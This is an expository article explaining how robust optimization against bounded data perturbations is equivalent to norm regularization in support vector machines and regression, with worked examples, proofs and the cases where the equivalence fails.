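# The equivalence between robust optimization and regularization in classifiers

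## What are regularization and robust optimization?

Regularization adds a penalty to a model's training loss, usually a norm (a measure of length) of the model's weights. The penalty is meant to limit overfitting, in which a model fits random quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data. Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems with uncertain data. It chooses the solution with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of allowed perturbations to the data.

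Regularization and robust optimization developed in different fields, but for some models they are the same calculation. In these models, the penalty on the weights equals the most extra loss an adversary could cause by moving the training data within a fixed limit. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved this for the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, and used the result to argue that robustness is the reason regularized SVMs do well on new data.

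### Linear classifiers and the norm penalty

*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) uses a spam filter as an example of a classifier. Its input x is a list of numbers, such as the frequencies of certain keywords in an email, and the label y is +1 for spam and −1 for a legitimate message. The training data are m emails that a person has already labeled. A linear classifier has one weight per keyword, collected in a vector w, and an offset b. It labels an email by the sign of the score w·x + b.

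The product y(w·x + b), here called the sample's margin, is positive when the classifier gets the sample right. The hinge loss turns the margin into a cost:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

The hinge loss is zero for samples with a margin of at least 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1. For example, a sample with a margin of 3 has a loss of 0, a sample with a margin of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and a misclassified sample with a margin of −1 has a loss of 2.

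One could train the filter by minimizing the sum of the hinge losses and nothing else. With many keywords and few emails this goes wrong in a familiar way. Some rare word happens to occur in three spam messages and in no legitimate one, a large weight on that word lowers the training loss, and the filter then condemns every new email that contains it. The SVM guards against such weights with a norm penalty. In the form that matters for the equivalence, it minimizes

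c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b))

over w and b, where the sum runs over the m samples and c sets the strength of the penalty. Most textbooks square the norm. As Xu and colleagues point out, squaring changes nothing except the value of c that leads to a given solution.

The penalty also has a geometric meaning. The Euclidean distance from a sample to the boundary between the two classes is the size of its score divided by the Euclidean length of w. With w = (3, −4), whose length is 5, a sample with a margin of 1 lies 0.2 from the boundary. If the weights and the offset are halved, a margin of 1 means a distance of 0.4. When the data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training sample correctly, the original SVM picks the boundary farthest from its nearest samples. This is equivalent to making w as short as possible while keeping every margin at 1 or more.

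The usual explanation for why short weight vectors should do better on new data comes from statistical learning theory. The penalty limits how complex a classifier training can produce, which limits how much the error on new data can differ from the training error. Xu and colleagues wanted an explanation that does not involve complexity. They treat the test samples as a perturbed copy of the training samples, and the penalty accounts for the effect of the perturbation.

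### The min-max problem

A robust version of the training problem has two players. The learner chooses w and b, and an adversary who has seen that choice moves each sample x_i by a perturbation δ_i so as to make the total loss as large as possible:

min over (w, b) of max over (δ_1, …, δ_m) in U of Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·(x_i + δ_i) + b))

The uncertainty set U contains the perturbations the adversary may choose. Nothing in the problem is random. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) contrasts this with stochastic optimization, which starts from a probability distribution over the uncertain quantities. Specifying a set requires less knowledge than specifying a distribution, and a computer can often solve the resulting problem quickly.

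Bertsimas and colleagues open with the example of an investor dividing money among ten risky assets using 300 past monthly returns. Solving the exact stochastic problem for eight target returns took about 5.2 hours in total, while solving 600 robust versions took under ten minutes. The exact solutions were somewhat better on the original data, as they had to be, but when random errors of up to 2% were added to the returns, at least one of the three robust methods did better than the exact solution every time. This result comes from a single random trial, though they describe it as typical.

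Classifiers need to be robust for several practical reasons. An image classifier should give the same answer when the picture changes slightly, spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, and the data a classifier is used on may be noisier than the data it was trained on.

The robust problem depends heavily on the shape of U. Under a per-sample budget (also called a box-type uncertainty set), the adversary may move each sample by up to a radius ε, regardless of how far it moves the others. A shared budget instead limits the sum of the movement sizes ‖δ_i‖ to at most c. With 1,000 samples and ε = c = 0.1, the movements can total 100 under the per-sample budget but only 0.1 under the shared budget, whether the adversary moves one sample or many.

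Robust optimization differs from two related ideas with similar names, robust statistics and stability. Robust statistics studies how an estimate responds to outliers or to a slight contamination of the assumed distribution. One of its tools, the influence function, measures the effect of an infinitesimal contamination. In learning theory, stability means that the learned function barely changes when one sample is removed from the training set. Both are ways of examining an existing algorithm, whereas robust optimization, as Xu and colleagues stress, is a way to turn one algorithm into another.

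### The largest change an adversary can make to a score

A perturbation δ changes the score w·x + b by w·δ. The adversary's whole problem, for one sample and a linear classifier, is therefore to make w·δ as large as possible, or as negative as possible, depending on the label. The two are equally easy, because −δ has the same length as δ. The answer is

max of w·δ over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε = ε‖w‖_*

where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of w, defined as the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ at most 1. The proof takes one line. Write δ as εu with ‖u‖ ≤ 1; then w·δ = ε(w·u), and the largest possible w·u is ‖w‖_* by definition.

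The dual norm depends on which norm measures δ. Three common choices are the Euclidean norm ℓ2, the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value of any coordinate) and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the coordinates' absolute values). They give different answers for w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1.

| Limit on the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Largest w·δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean length at most 0.1 | ℓ2, equal to 5 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 |
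| ℓ∞: every coordinate at most 0.1 in size | ℓ1, equal to 7 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| ℓ1: sizes of the coordinates add up to at most 0.1 | ℓ∞, equal to 4 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

Under the Euclidean limit, the adversary can move a fixed distance and does best by moving along w. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the adversary shifts both by the full 0.1 in the harmful direction, for a total effect of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The ℓ1 limit caps the total movement across coordinates, so the adversary does best by moving only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight.

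These differences are small in two dimensions. But with 10,000 features, all of weight 1, and ε = 0.1, the ℓ1 adversary can change the score by up to 0.1, the Euclidean adversary by up to 10 and the ℓ∞ adversary by up to 1,000. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm it refers to.

*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) states the general rule behind the pairing in the table. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the dual of a dual norm is the original norm. The identity can therefore be read in either direction. Someone worried about small changes to every feature at once can look at the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and someone who already penalizes the ℓ1 norm can check whether those are the changes they had reason to worry about.

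### Forerunners in regression

The link between noisy data and weight penalties first appeared in regression, before the SVM result. In regression, the model predicts a number, and the loss is some measure of the residual, the gap between the prediction and the target.

Neural network practitioners had found that adding a little random noise to the inputs at each pass through the data often made the network do better on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analyzed this practice by expanding the network's output in a Taylor series, assuming noise with mean zero and variance η², independent across the inputs. The terms linear in the noise average to zero, and the terms of order η² add a penalty to the ordinary squared error, a form that Bishop credits to earlier work by Webb. This penalty contains second derivatives of the network and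 has no lower bound, so it is unsuitable for direct minimization. Bishop's own contribution was to show that, to order η², the second-derivative term vanishes at the minimum. The remaining penalty is the sum of the squared first derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, a type of penalty named after the mathematician Tikhonov.

For a linear model, those derivatives are the weights, so the penalty becomes the squared Euclidean norm of w. The approximation is then exact, and the noise raises the expected squared error by η²‖w‖². For w = (3, −4) and η = 0.1, the increase is 0.25. For a network, the approximation holds only when the noise is small.

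Bishop's penalty is an average over random noise, whereas an adversary picks the worst perturbation for each sample. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) use the dual-norm identity in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* to show that an adversary with a budget ε for each sample turns a residual of size r into r + ε‖w‖_*. With a Euclidean budget of 0.1 and the same weights, the squared error rises from r² to (r + 0.5)², an increase of r + 0.25. Random noise adds the same amount to the expected squared error of every sample, while the adversary adds more where the residual is already large.

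The worst-case version came two years after Bishop's paper. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, considered a table of inputs X and a column of targets y, both known only up to a bounded error, and minimized the largest possible length of the residual vector Xw − y. Suppose the errors ΔX and Δy, taken together as one matrix, have a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) of at most ρ. In the form that Bertsimas and colleagues give, the robust problem is then the same as minimizing

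‖Xw − y‖ + ρ√(‖w‖² + 1)

with Euclidean norms throughout. The odd-looking 1 comes from the uncertain targets. The errors change the residual by ΔXw − Δy, which is the combined error matrix applied to the vector (w, −1), and the length of that vector is √(‖w‖² + 1). If only the inputs are uncertain, the 1 disappears and the penalty is ρ‖w‖. El Ghaoui and Lebret saw a practical gain in this. The strength of a Tikhonov penalty is usually a matter of trial and error, and here it follows from a stated bound on the errors in the data.

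Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, then found the uncertainty set behind the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the ℓ1 norm of the weights and tends to set many of them exactly to zero. The set limits the error feature by feature. Each column of X, which holds one feature's values across all the samples, may move by a vector δ_j of Euclidean length at most c_j, independently of the other columns. The worst-case residual is exactly

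‖y − Xw‖ + Σ c_j|w_j|

and the proof needs only two steps. The perturbations add −Σ w_jδ_j to the residual vector, so by the triangle inequality its length cannot grow by more than Σ c_j|w_j|. The adversary can reach that bound by pointing every w_jδ_j directly away from the residual, so that all the changes line up and lengthen it. With w = (3, −4) and both c_j equal to 0.1, the penalty is 0.7. A single Frobenius budget of 0.1 for the whole table would give 0.5, since the columns would have to share it.

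This reading ties each coefficient c_j to the noise in feature j, so a feature measured less reliably should get a larger c_j and a heavier penalty. It also helps explain why some weights are zero. Roughly, a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it stays relevant under every perturbation the set allows. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) includes the result as a theorem. The identity holds for the length of the residual, whereas the usual Lasso squares it. The two versions have the same solutions with a suitable change of coefficient, but that change depends on the size of the residual, so the coefficient in the usual Lasso is not simply the size of the noise.

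### Why classification was still open

All the exact results above rely on the loss being a norm, because the adversary can then lengthen any residual, even zero, by the full amount of the penalty. This holds provided the uncertainty set suits the norm, a condition that Bertsimas and Copenhaver later made precise. The hinge loss is flat on one side, so the adversary cannot always increase it by the full penalty.

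With w = (3, −4) again, a Euclidean perturbation of size 0.1 can lower a sample's margin by 0.5. If a misclassified sample's margin falls from −1 to −1.5, its hinge loss rises by the full 0.5, from 2 to 2.5. If a sample's margin falls from 1.2 to 0.7, its loss rises by only 0.3, because the hinge loss is zero until the margin drops below 1. A sample whose margin falls from 3 to 2.5 still has zero loss. The increase in loss depends on where the samples lie, and the regression proofs don't give a formula of the form "loss plus penalty". Bishop's method extends to one classification loss, the cross-entropy, although the penalty no longer has the standard Tikhonov form. It doesn't extend to the hinge loss, because a Taylor expansion isn't valid at the kink where the margin is 1.

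Researchers had been building robust classifiers for several years, but according to Xu and colleagues, almost all had started from an SVM that already contained a norm penalty and then made its loss term robust. Such a model may be useful, but because it includes the penalty from the start, it cannot show whether the penalty is itself a form of robustness. These models also gave the adversary a separate budget for each sample, which let it push all the samples in a harmful direction at once, and the resulting classifiers were often too cautious. Bhattacharyya had come closest in 2004 by relating a robust formulation to the regularized SVM, but only with a non-standard loss that does not bound the number of classification errors. Xu and colleagues removed the penalty, gave the adversary one budget shared across all samples, and recovered the exact norm penalty for non-separable training data.

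## What did Xu, Caramanis and Mannor prove about support vector machines?

The main theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns non-separable training data, which no linear classifier labels without error. For such data, every choice of weights w and offset b satisfies

max over Σ‖δ_i‖ ≤ c of Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·(x_i + δ_i) + b)) = c‖w‖_* + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b))

The left side is the largest total hinge loss an adversary can cause by moving the samples within a shared budget c. The right side is the ordinary total hinge loss plus c times the dual norm of the weights. Minimizing the left side is the robust problem, which has no penalty term, and minimizing the right side is the regularized SVM.

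Xu, Caramanis and Mannor measure the weights in ‖·‖ and the perturbations in the dual norm. The notation here is reversed, but the result is the same. It is Theorem 3 in the published 2009 article and Corollary 4 in a 2008 preprint.

The two objectives are equal for every w and b, not only at the solution. If someone stops a training run halfway, or gets a linear classifier from some other algorithm, the penalized loss of that classifier still equals its worst-case loss.

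### An example on a line

Suppose three training points lie on a line, with −1 and 3 labeled +1 and 0 labeled −1. The point labeled −1 lies between the other two, so no threshold separates the classes. Let w = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5. The points at −1, 0 and 3 then have margins of −1, 0 and 3, and hinge losses of 2, 1 and 0.

| Adversary's move | Loss of the point at −1 | Loss of the point at 0 | Loss of the point at 3 | Total |
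| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| −1 to −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| −1 to −1.25 and 0 to 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 3 to 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

No move within the budget brings the total above 3.5. In one dimension the dual norm of w is its absolute value, so the penalized loss is 3 + 0.5 × 1, also 3.5. With w = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the ordinary loss is 2.5, and the worst-case and penalized losses are both 2.75. Training would choose neither classifier, because the minimum is 2, at w = 0 and b = 1. That classifier labels every point positive regardless of the input, so no perturbation can increase its loss.

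In *Robustness, Risk, and Regularization in Support Vector Machines*, an early version of the paper, Xu, Mannor and Caramanis (2008) traced the excessive caution of previous robust classifiers to how the problem was formulated. A common SVM formulation gives each sample a slack variable ξ_i, requires ξ_i ≥ 0 and ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b), and minimizes the sum of the slacks. Standard robust optimization then requires each constraint to hold for every perturbation in the uncertainty set. But each constraint involves only one sample, so its worst case uses the whole perturbation budget on that sample, and the same budget is used again for the next constraint.

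In the example, the slacks become 2.5, 1.5 and 0. Their total is 4, but the true worst case is 3.5, because each sample now has its own budget of 0.5 instead of sharing one. Xu and colleagues avoided this by starting from the unconstrained SVM, so that the adversary maximizes the sum of the losses and has to divide one budget among the samples.

### Uncertainty sets that give the same penalty

The shared budget belongs to a family of uncertainty sets that all lead to the same penalty. To define the family, Xu and colleagues begin with the perturbations available for a single sample. They call a set N0 of such perturbations an atomic uncertainty set if it meets two conditions:

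- N0 contains the zero perturbation.
- For every w, the largest value of w·δ over N0 is finite and equals the largest value of −w·δ.

The second condition means, roughly, that N0 is bounded and symmetric. All norm balls and ellipsoids centered at zero satisfy it. The interval from −1 to 2 doesn't, because with w = 1 the adversary could raise a score by 2 but lower it by only 1, so the damage it could do would depend on the sample's label.

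A sublinear aggregated uncertainty set N is any set of joint perturbations (δ_1, …, δ_m) of all m samples that contains a set N⁻ and lies inside a set N⁺. In N⁻, one sample moves by an element of N0 and the others stay where they are. In N⁺, each sample i moves by α_i times an element of N0, where the shares α_i can be any nonnegative numbers that add up to 1.

Suppose N0 is the ball of radius c. Then N⁺ is the set of perturbations with a shared budget, Σ‖δ_i‖ ≤ c, and N⁻ lets the adversary pick one sample and move it by up to c. Xu and colleagues also give an example between the two, the set of perturbations with Σ√(c‖δ_i‖) ≤ c. This set also lets a single sample move by c, but if two samples move equally, each can move by only c/4, and if ten do, each can move by only c/100. The worst-case loss is the same for all three sets because the adversary never gains by spreading the budget across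 samples.

The general result, Proposition 4 in the published article, covers every set N in the family. It also lets the objective include an arbitrary function r(w, b). For non-separable data, the worst-case objective equals

r(w, b) + max over δ in N0 of w·δ + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b))

Only N0 appears in this expression, so the penalty depends on how the adversary can move one sample, not on the rules for combining movements across samples. If r is already a penalty, robustness adds a second one. Setting r to zero and N0 to the ball of radius c gives Theorem 3.

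A per-sample budget falls outside the family. The smallest per-sample budget that contains the shared budget allows movements that add up to mc, where m is the number of training samples, and according to Xu and colleagues the penalty coefficient can then be as large as mc. Summaries of the theorem sometimes omit this distinction. The introduction to Ginodi's master's thesis, *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2010), correctly gives the formula with one budget for all the samples, but the abstract describes an adversary who may move the points "within a ball of pre-determined radius".

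### The proof

For fixed w and b, let L be the ordinary total hinge loss and let s be the largest value of w·δ over N0. When N0 is the ball of radius c, s equals c‖w‖_*. To show that the worst-case total loss is L + s, the proof bounds it from below using the smaller set N⁻ and from above using the larger set N⁺.

For the lower bound, the adversary needs a move that raises the total by s. Because the data are non-separable, for any w and b at least one sample has a margin of zero or less. Its hinge loss is at least 1, so it is on the sloping part of the loss. The adversary moves this sample in the most harmful direction and leaves the others alone. Because N0 is symmetric, the margin can fall by s whether the label is +1 or −1. The loss on the slope rises by the same amount, so the total becomes L + s. This move lies in N⁻, so it is available under every set in the family.

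For the upper bound, consider any perturbation in N⁺. Sample i moves by α_iδ_i, so its margin falls by at most α_i s. The hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, which in symbols is

max(0, a + t) ≤ max(0, a) + t for every t ≥ 0

The loss of sample i therefore rises by at most α_i s. The shares α_i add up to 1, so the total loss rises by at most s. Every set N in the family lies between N⁻ and N⁺, so its worst-case loss is exactly L + s. Adding r(w, b) to both sides and minimizing over w and b shows that the two training problems are equivalent.

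In the three-point example, the points at −1 and 0 are both on the slope, so the adversary could use the budget on either or split it between them. Using it on the point at 3 had no effect.

The proof's upper bound holds for any training data, but the lower bound requires a sample on the sloping part of the hinge loss. Non-separable data always contain such a sample. For separable data, the penalized loss is still at least as large as the worst-case loss, but the two may differ.

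The proof also shows why the flat part of the hinge loss does not break the equivalence. Under a shared budget, the adversary can choose a sample that the classifier already gets wrong, where the loss is not flat, and the extra loss then depends only on w.

### The norm and its square

The penalty in the theorem is c‖w‖_*, whereas the usual SVM penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖² with the Euclidean norm. No fixed uncertainty set can make the equality hold for every w and b with the squared penalty, because doubling the weights doubles the largest effect that a perturbation in the set can have on the score, but quadruples the squared penalty.

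The two versions of the SVM still share their solutions because the hinge loss and the norm are both convex. When w gets slightly longer, the norm penalty grows by c per unit of length and the squared penalty grows by λ‖w‖ per unit. A nonzero solution w of the usual SVM therefore also solves the other problem with c = λ‖w‖, which makes the two rates equal.

Suppose an SVM trained with λ = 0.5 on non-separable data returns weights of length 4. The same classifier solves the robust problem with a total budget of 2. With 1,000 training samples, this budget allows an average movement of 0.002 per sample. Because the budget depends on the length of the solution, the same λ can give very different amounts of protection on different data sets.

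The early version of the paper contains another way to get the square. Ordinary robust optimization gives the same guarantee for every perturbation in the uncertainty set and none for perturbations outside it. Xu and colleagues studied a softer form, called comprehensive robustness, in which the guarantee weakens as the perturbation grows. They showed that this form is equivalent to regularization with any convex regularizer, including those based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

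A single misclassified sample shows how a soft limit can lead to a squared norm. Suppose the adversary may move the sample by any δ, but ‖δ‖²/(2λ) is subtracted from the gain w·δ. The net gain is largest at δ = λw, up to the sign that the label determines, where it equals λ‖w‖² − (λ/2)‖w‖² = (λ/2)‖w‖², the usual penalty. The published article omits comprehensive robustness and considers only fixed uncertainty sets.

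### Kernels

Many classification problems need a curved boundary. A kernel SVM maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in a feature space and trains a linear classifier there. The feature space can have infinitely many dimensions, but the algorithm never has to compute Φ(x). It uses only inner products between mapped points, which a kernel function k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′) gives directly.

Since the classifier is linear in the feature space, the theorem carries over with almost no change. Xu and colleagues state the general version as Theorem 5 and the norm version as Corollary 6. If the mapped samples are non-separable, the largest total hinge loss over all perturbations with Σ‖δ_i‖_H ≤ c equals the total without perturbations plus c‖w‖_H, where ‖·‖_H is the length of a vector in the feature space. This norm is its own dual, like the Euclidean norm, so the same norm measures the perturbations and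 the weights.

The perturbations now act on the mapped points Φ(x_i) rather than the inputs x_i. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the adversary may move Φ(x_i) to a point that doesn't correspond to any input. For example, if the inputs are photographs, there may be no photograph that maps to the perturbed point.

Lemma 7 in the paper relates perturbations of an input to perturbations of its image in the feature space. The squared distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). Suppose that for nearby inputs this squared distance is at most f(‖x − x′‖²), where f is continuous, never decreases and is zero at zero. Then changing an input by a small δ moves its image by at most √(f(‖δ‖²)). Any continuous kernel on a bounded set of inputs meets this condition.

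The Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) is a common choice. With this kernel, moving an input by a distance d moves its image in feature space by √(2 − 2exp(−d²/2)), which is never more than d. For d = 0.1, the image moves by about 0.0999. A classifier protected against all feature-space perturbations with a total length of 0.1 is therefore also protected against all input perturbations with a total length of 0.1.

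However far an input moves, its image under the Gaussian kernel moves by less than √2, about 1.41. An adversary with a feature-space budget of 1.5 could therefore replace one training input with any other input. Protection in the feature space is thus stronger than protection against small changes to the inputs, and may be much stronger than the user wants. The Gaussian kernel also makes distinct training samples separable in the feature space, so the penalized loss is in general only an upper bound on the worst case.

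### Setting c from a model of the noise

People usually choose the strength of a penalty by cross-validation, which trains the model with several values and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. If c is a budget for perturbations, information about the noise could replace some of this trial and error. Xu and colleagues describe two ways to choose c from such information.

In the first, the perturbations are random and follow a known joint distribution. A chance-constrained classifier minimizes the level l that the total loss on the noisy data stays below with probability at least 1 − η. With η = 0.05, the loss exceeds l at most 5% of the time. This problem is generally intractable, but the theorem gives an upper bound on it. Let c* be the 1 − η quantile of the total length of the perturbations. Whenever the total length is at most c*, the loss on the noisy data is at most c*‖w‖_*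 plus the ordinary loss, for every w and b at once. The SVM with c = c* minimizes this bound. One can estimate c* by drawing the noise many times, adding up the lengths of the perturbations in each draw, and taking the 1 − η quantile of these totals.

Suppose 1,000 samples have perturbations whose lengths are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2. The total length averages 100 and stays below about 103 in 95% of draws, so c* is about 103. Several earlier formulations required the constraints for all the samples to hold together with high probability. In this example, a single limit on each perturbation's length would have to be almost 0.2 to cover all 1,000 samples with 95% probability, which allows a total length of nearly 200.

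The lower figure still overestimates the loss from random noise, because the bound uses only the lengths of the perturbations and assumes that they all point in the most harmful direction. In 100 dimensions, noise in a random direction typically changes a score by about a tenth of the largest possible amount, and half the time it increases the margin. The bound is much closer to the actual loss when the errors are systematic and point in a common direction.

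The second approach puts a prior distribution on the total size c of the perturbations and minimizes the worst-case loss averaged over this prior. By the theorem, the worst-case loss for a given c is c‖w‖_* plus a term that does not depend on c. The average is therefore c̄‖w‖_* plus the same term, where c̄ is the mean of the prior, and the spread around the mean makes no difference. For example, if c is 1 with probability 0.75 and 5 with probability 0.25, the coefficient of ‖w‖_* is 2.

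Xu and colleagues suggest this method for a training set that combines several data sets whose noise levels are known. They point out that interpreting regularization as robustness makes the method usable, since few people would have a prior over regularization coefficients, but someone who knows the measuring instruments may well have one over the size of the errors. The quality of the answer depends on how realistic it is to assume that the adversary uses the whole budget to do the most damage.

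### Fitting the penalty to the shape of the noise

A Euclidean penalty corresponds to a Euclidean ball of perturbations, in which errors are equally likely in every direction. When the real noise has a different shape, Xu and colleagues advise choosing the uncertainty set N0 to match it and using the corresponding penalty.

An ellipsoid can model noise that is larger in some features than in others. If the error in feature j has scale s_j, a natural choice for N0 is the set of δ with Σ(δ_j/s_j)² ≤ c², and the penalty becomes c√(Σ s_j²w_j²). For w = (3, −4) and c = 0.1, the ordinary Euclidean penalty is 0.5. If the second feature is ten times as accurate as the first, with scales 1 and 0.1, the penalty drops to about 0.3, because the large weight on the accurate feature now adds very little.

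People often rescale features before training so that each has about the same variance, which tends to improve results on new data. The ellipsoid above gives a reason for this practice, since dividing each feature by s_j and then applying the Euclidean penalty is the same as using that ellipsoid. Rescaling by the standard deviation therefore amounts to assuming that each feature's noise is proportional to its spread, which someone who knows the measurements could check.

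The published article works out a less familiar case, in which photographs are taken under very different background light. A change in the light alters every pixel considerably, but by nearly the same amount. Xu and colleagues therefore limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ to c1. They also subtract the average of δ from every pixel of δ and limit the length of the result to c2, which is much smaller than c1. The penalty has no simple norm formula, but the training problem is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem for which efficient solvers exist.

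Suppose an image has two pixels, with c1 = 1 and c2 = 0.01. The weights (1, 1) measure total brightness, which changes with the light, and their penalty is √2, about 1.41. The weights (1, −1) measure the contrast between the pixels, which hardly changes, and their penalty is about 0.014. The Euclidean norm would penalize both equally. A classifier trained with the fitted penalty can therefore rely on contrast with almost no penalty.

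A 2008 preprint had a method for unknown noise in place of this example. Xu and colleagues suggested splitting the training samples into two equal halves and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. The directions of the differences would then indicate which norm to use, and their total size would indicate c. The preprint gave no rule for matching samples between the halves, though the choice of rule would affect the measured differences.

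The theorem also offers an explanation for an experimental finding by Trafalis and Gilbert. In 2007 they observed that an ordinary regularized SVM often does better than a robust classifier with a per-sample budget when the noise is neutral rather than adversarial. The robust classifier gives up accuracy to guard against coordinated shifts, which neutral noise seldom produces.

Other researchers have since built classifiers by modeling the noise, without an explicit penalty. Ginodi replaces each training point with a Gaussian cloud centered on it. An adversary chooses the cloud's shape, subject to a limit on its total variance, and the loss is the average hinge loss over the cloud. The tuning parameter is the variance of the noise, which one can estimate from knowledge of the application. In Ginodi's experiments, this method did as well as an SVM, and slightly better in some cases.

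*An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) introduces uncertainty sets for quantities that are always positive. One of its experiments removes the penalty from an SVM and uses these sets to make the constraint for each sample robust. On a standard wine-quality data set, this had a similar effect on test accuracy to an explicit penalty. Each sample has its own uncertainty set, so the exact theorem of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor does not apply, and the similarity is an empirical finding.

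### Independent discovery and structured outputs

Dimitris Bertsimas and Apostolos Fertis found the equivalence for linear classifiers independently in 2008, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Fertis also describes the two discoveries as independent and simultaneous in *A robust optimization approach to statistical estimation problems*, the doctoral thesis he completed at MIT in 2009 under Bertsimas. He covers uncertainty sets of several sizes and structures and shows that each resulting min-max problem can be written as a regularization problem. He also treats logistic regression, a classifier that predicts probabilities, with errors in the inputs, the labels or both. All of these versions lead to convex problems, and the robust estimators had a higher success rate on new data than the ordinary ones. Bertsimas and Copenhaver later extended the question of equivalence from ordinary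 regression to matrix problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a table.

Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, extended the analysis to classifiers whose output has several connected parts, such as grammatical tags for the words in a sentence, where the right tag for one word depends on the tags of its neighbors. A structural SVM scores each complete output using features of the input and output together, and Torkamani and Lowd let the adversary perturb those features.

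For an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, they again obtained the ordinary training problem plus a penalty based on the dual norm. They also considered polyhedra, sets defined by linear inequalities such as separate limits on individual features and on their sums. The added penalty is then linear in a transformed set of weights that depends on the inequalities. This follows from linear programming duality, by which the largest w·δ subject to Aδ ≤ q equals the smallest q·v over vectors v ≥ 0 with Aᵀv = w. Ellipsoids and polyhedra can also be combined, so a user who knows several facts about the noise can build all of them into one penalty. In experiments on real data, the robust models did better than ordinary structural SVMs when the test data had drifted from the training distribution.

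## When does the equivalence fail?

The main theorem of Xu and colleagues relies on at least one sample lying on the sloping part of the hinge loss. If the data are separable, some classifiers may have no such sample, and the robust and penalized problems can then have different solutions.

### Two samples on a line

Suppose one sample lies at +2 with label +1, another at −2 with label −1, and the adversary has a shared budget of c = 0.5. With b = 0, both margins equal 2w. The hinge losses reach zero at w = 0.5, and increasing w further only increases the penalty. The penalized problem therefore has a single solution, w = 0.5 and b = 0, with a penalized loss of 0.25.

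In the robust problem, the adversary does best by using its whole budget on one sample, which lowers that sample's margin from 2w to 1.5w. If w is at least 2/3, the margin stays at 1 or more and the loss stays at zero. So with b = 0, every w ≥ 2/3 solves the robust problem, but w = 0.5 does not.

| w (with b = 0) | Ordinary loss | Penalized loss | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
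| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The penalized and worst-case losses agree up to w = 0.5 and then separate. In general, they are equal for a given nonzero w exactly when at least one sample lies on or inside the margin, meaning that y(w·x + b) is at most 1. If every margin exceeds 1 and the smallest is μ, the adversary has to use up μ − 1 of its effect before the loss starts to rise. The worst-case loss is then

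max(0, c‖w‖_* − (μ − 1))

At w = 0.6, for example, the smallest margin is 1.2, so the worst-case loss is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the penalized loss is only an upper bound on it.

The robust problem in this example also doesn't keep the weights small, since w = 1,000 is as good a solution as w = 1. With large weights, the offset can move the boundary to any point strictly between −1.5 and 1.5 while the worst-case loss stays at zero. The robust problem therefore does not favor the widest margin, unlike the penalized problem, whose penalty puts the boundary halfway between the samples.

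### How large the budget has to be

The size of the budget determines whether the solutions differ. For a separable data set, let M be the largest possible distance between a linear boundary that classifies every sample correctly and the sample nearest to it. In the example, M is 2.

If c is less than M, the robust problem and the penalized SVM have no solution in common. There is a boundary that the adversary cannot push any sample across, and scaling up that boundary's weights brings the worst-case loss to zero. The penalized SVM instead returns the maximum-margin classifier, whose penalized loss is c/M, or 0.25 in the example.

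If c is greater than M, every boundary either misclassifies a sample or has a sample within the adversary's reach. Shrinking the weights of a classifier whose margins are all above 1 can then lower its worst-case loss, so no such classifier solves the robust problem. All solutions to the robust problem therefore lie where the two objectives agree, so the two problems have the same solutions again. With c = 3 in the example, the solution to both problems is w = 0.5 and b = 0, with a loss of 1.5.

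The penalized SVM never returns a classifier with all its margins above 1, because slightly smaller weights would reduce the penalty without increasing the hinge loss. At the SVM's solution, the penalized loss therefore always equals the worst-case loss, even for separable data. The equivalence fails when the adversary's budget is small because another classifier can then do better against the same adversary.

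### Gaussian kernels

Corollary 6 of Xu and colleagues requires non-separable data. When the samples are distinct, a Gaussian kernel always makes them separable, so the corollary never applies directly to the Gaussian-kernel SVM, one of the most widely used kernel SVMs.

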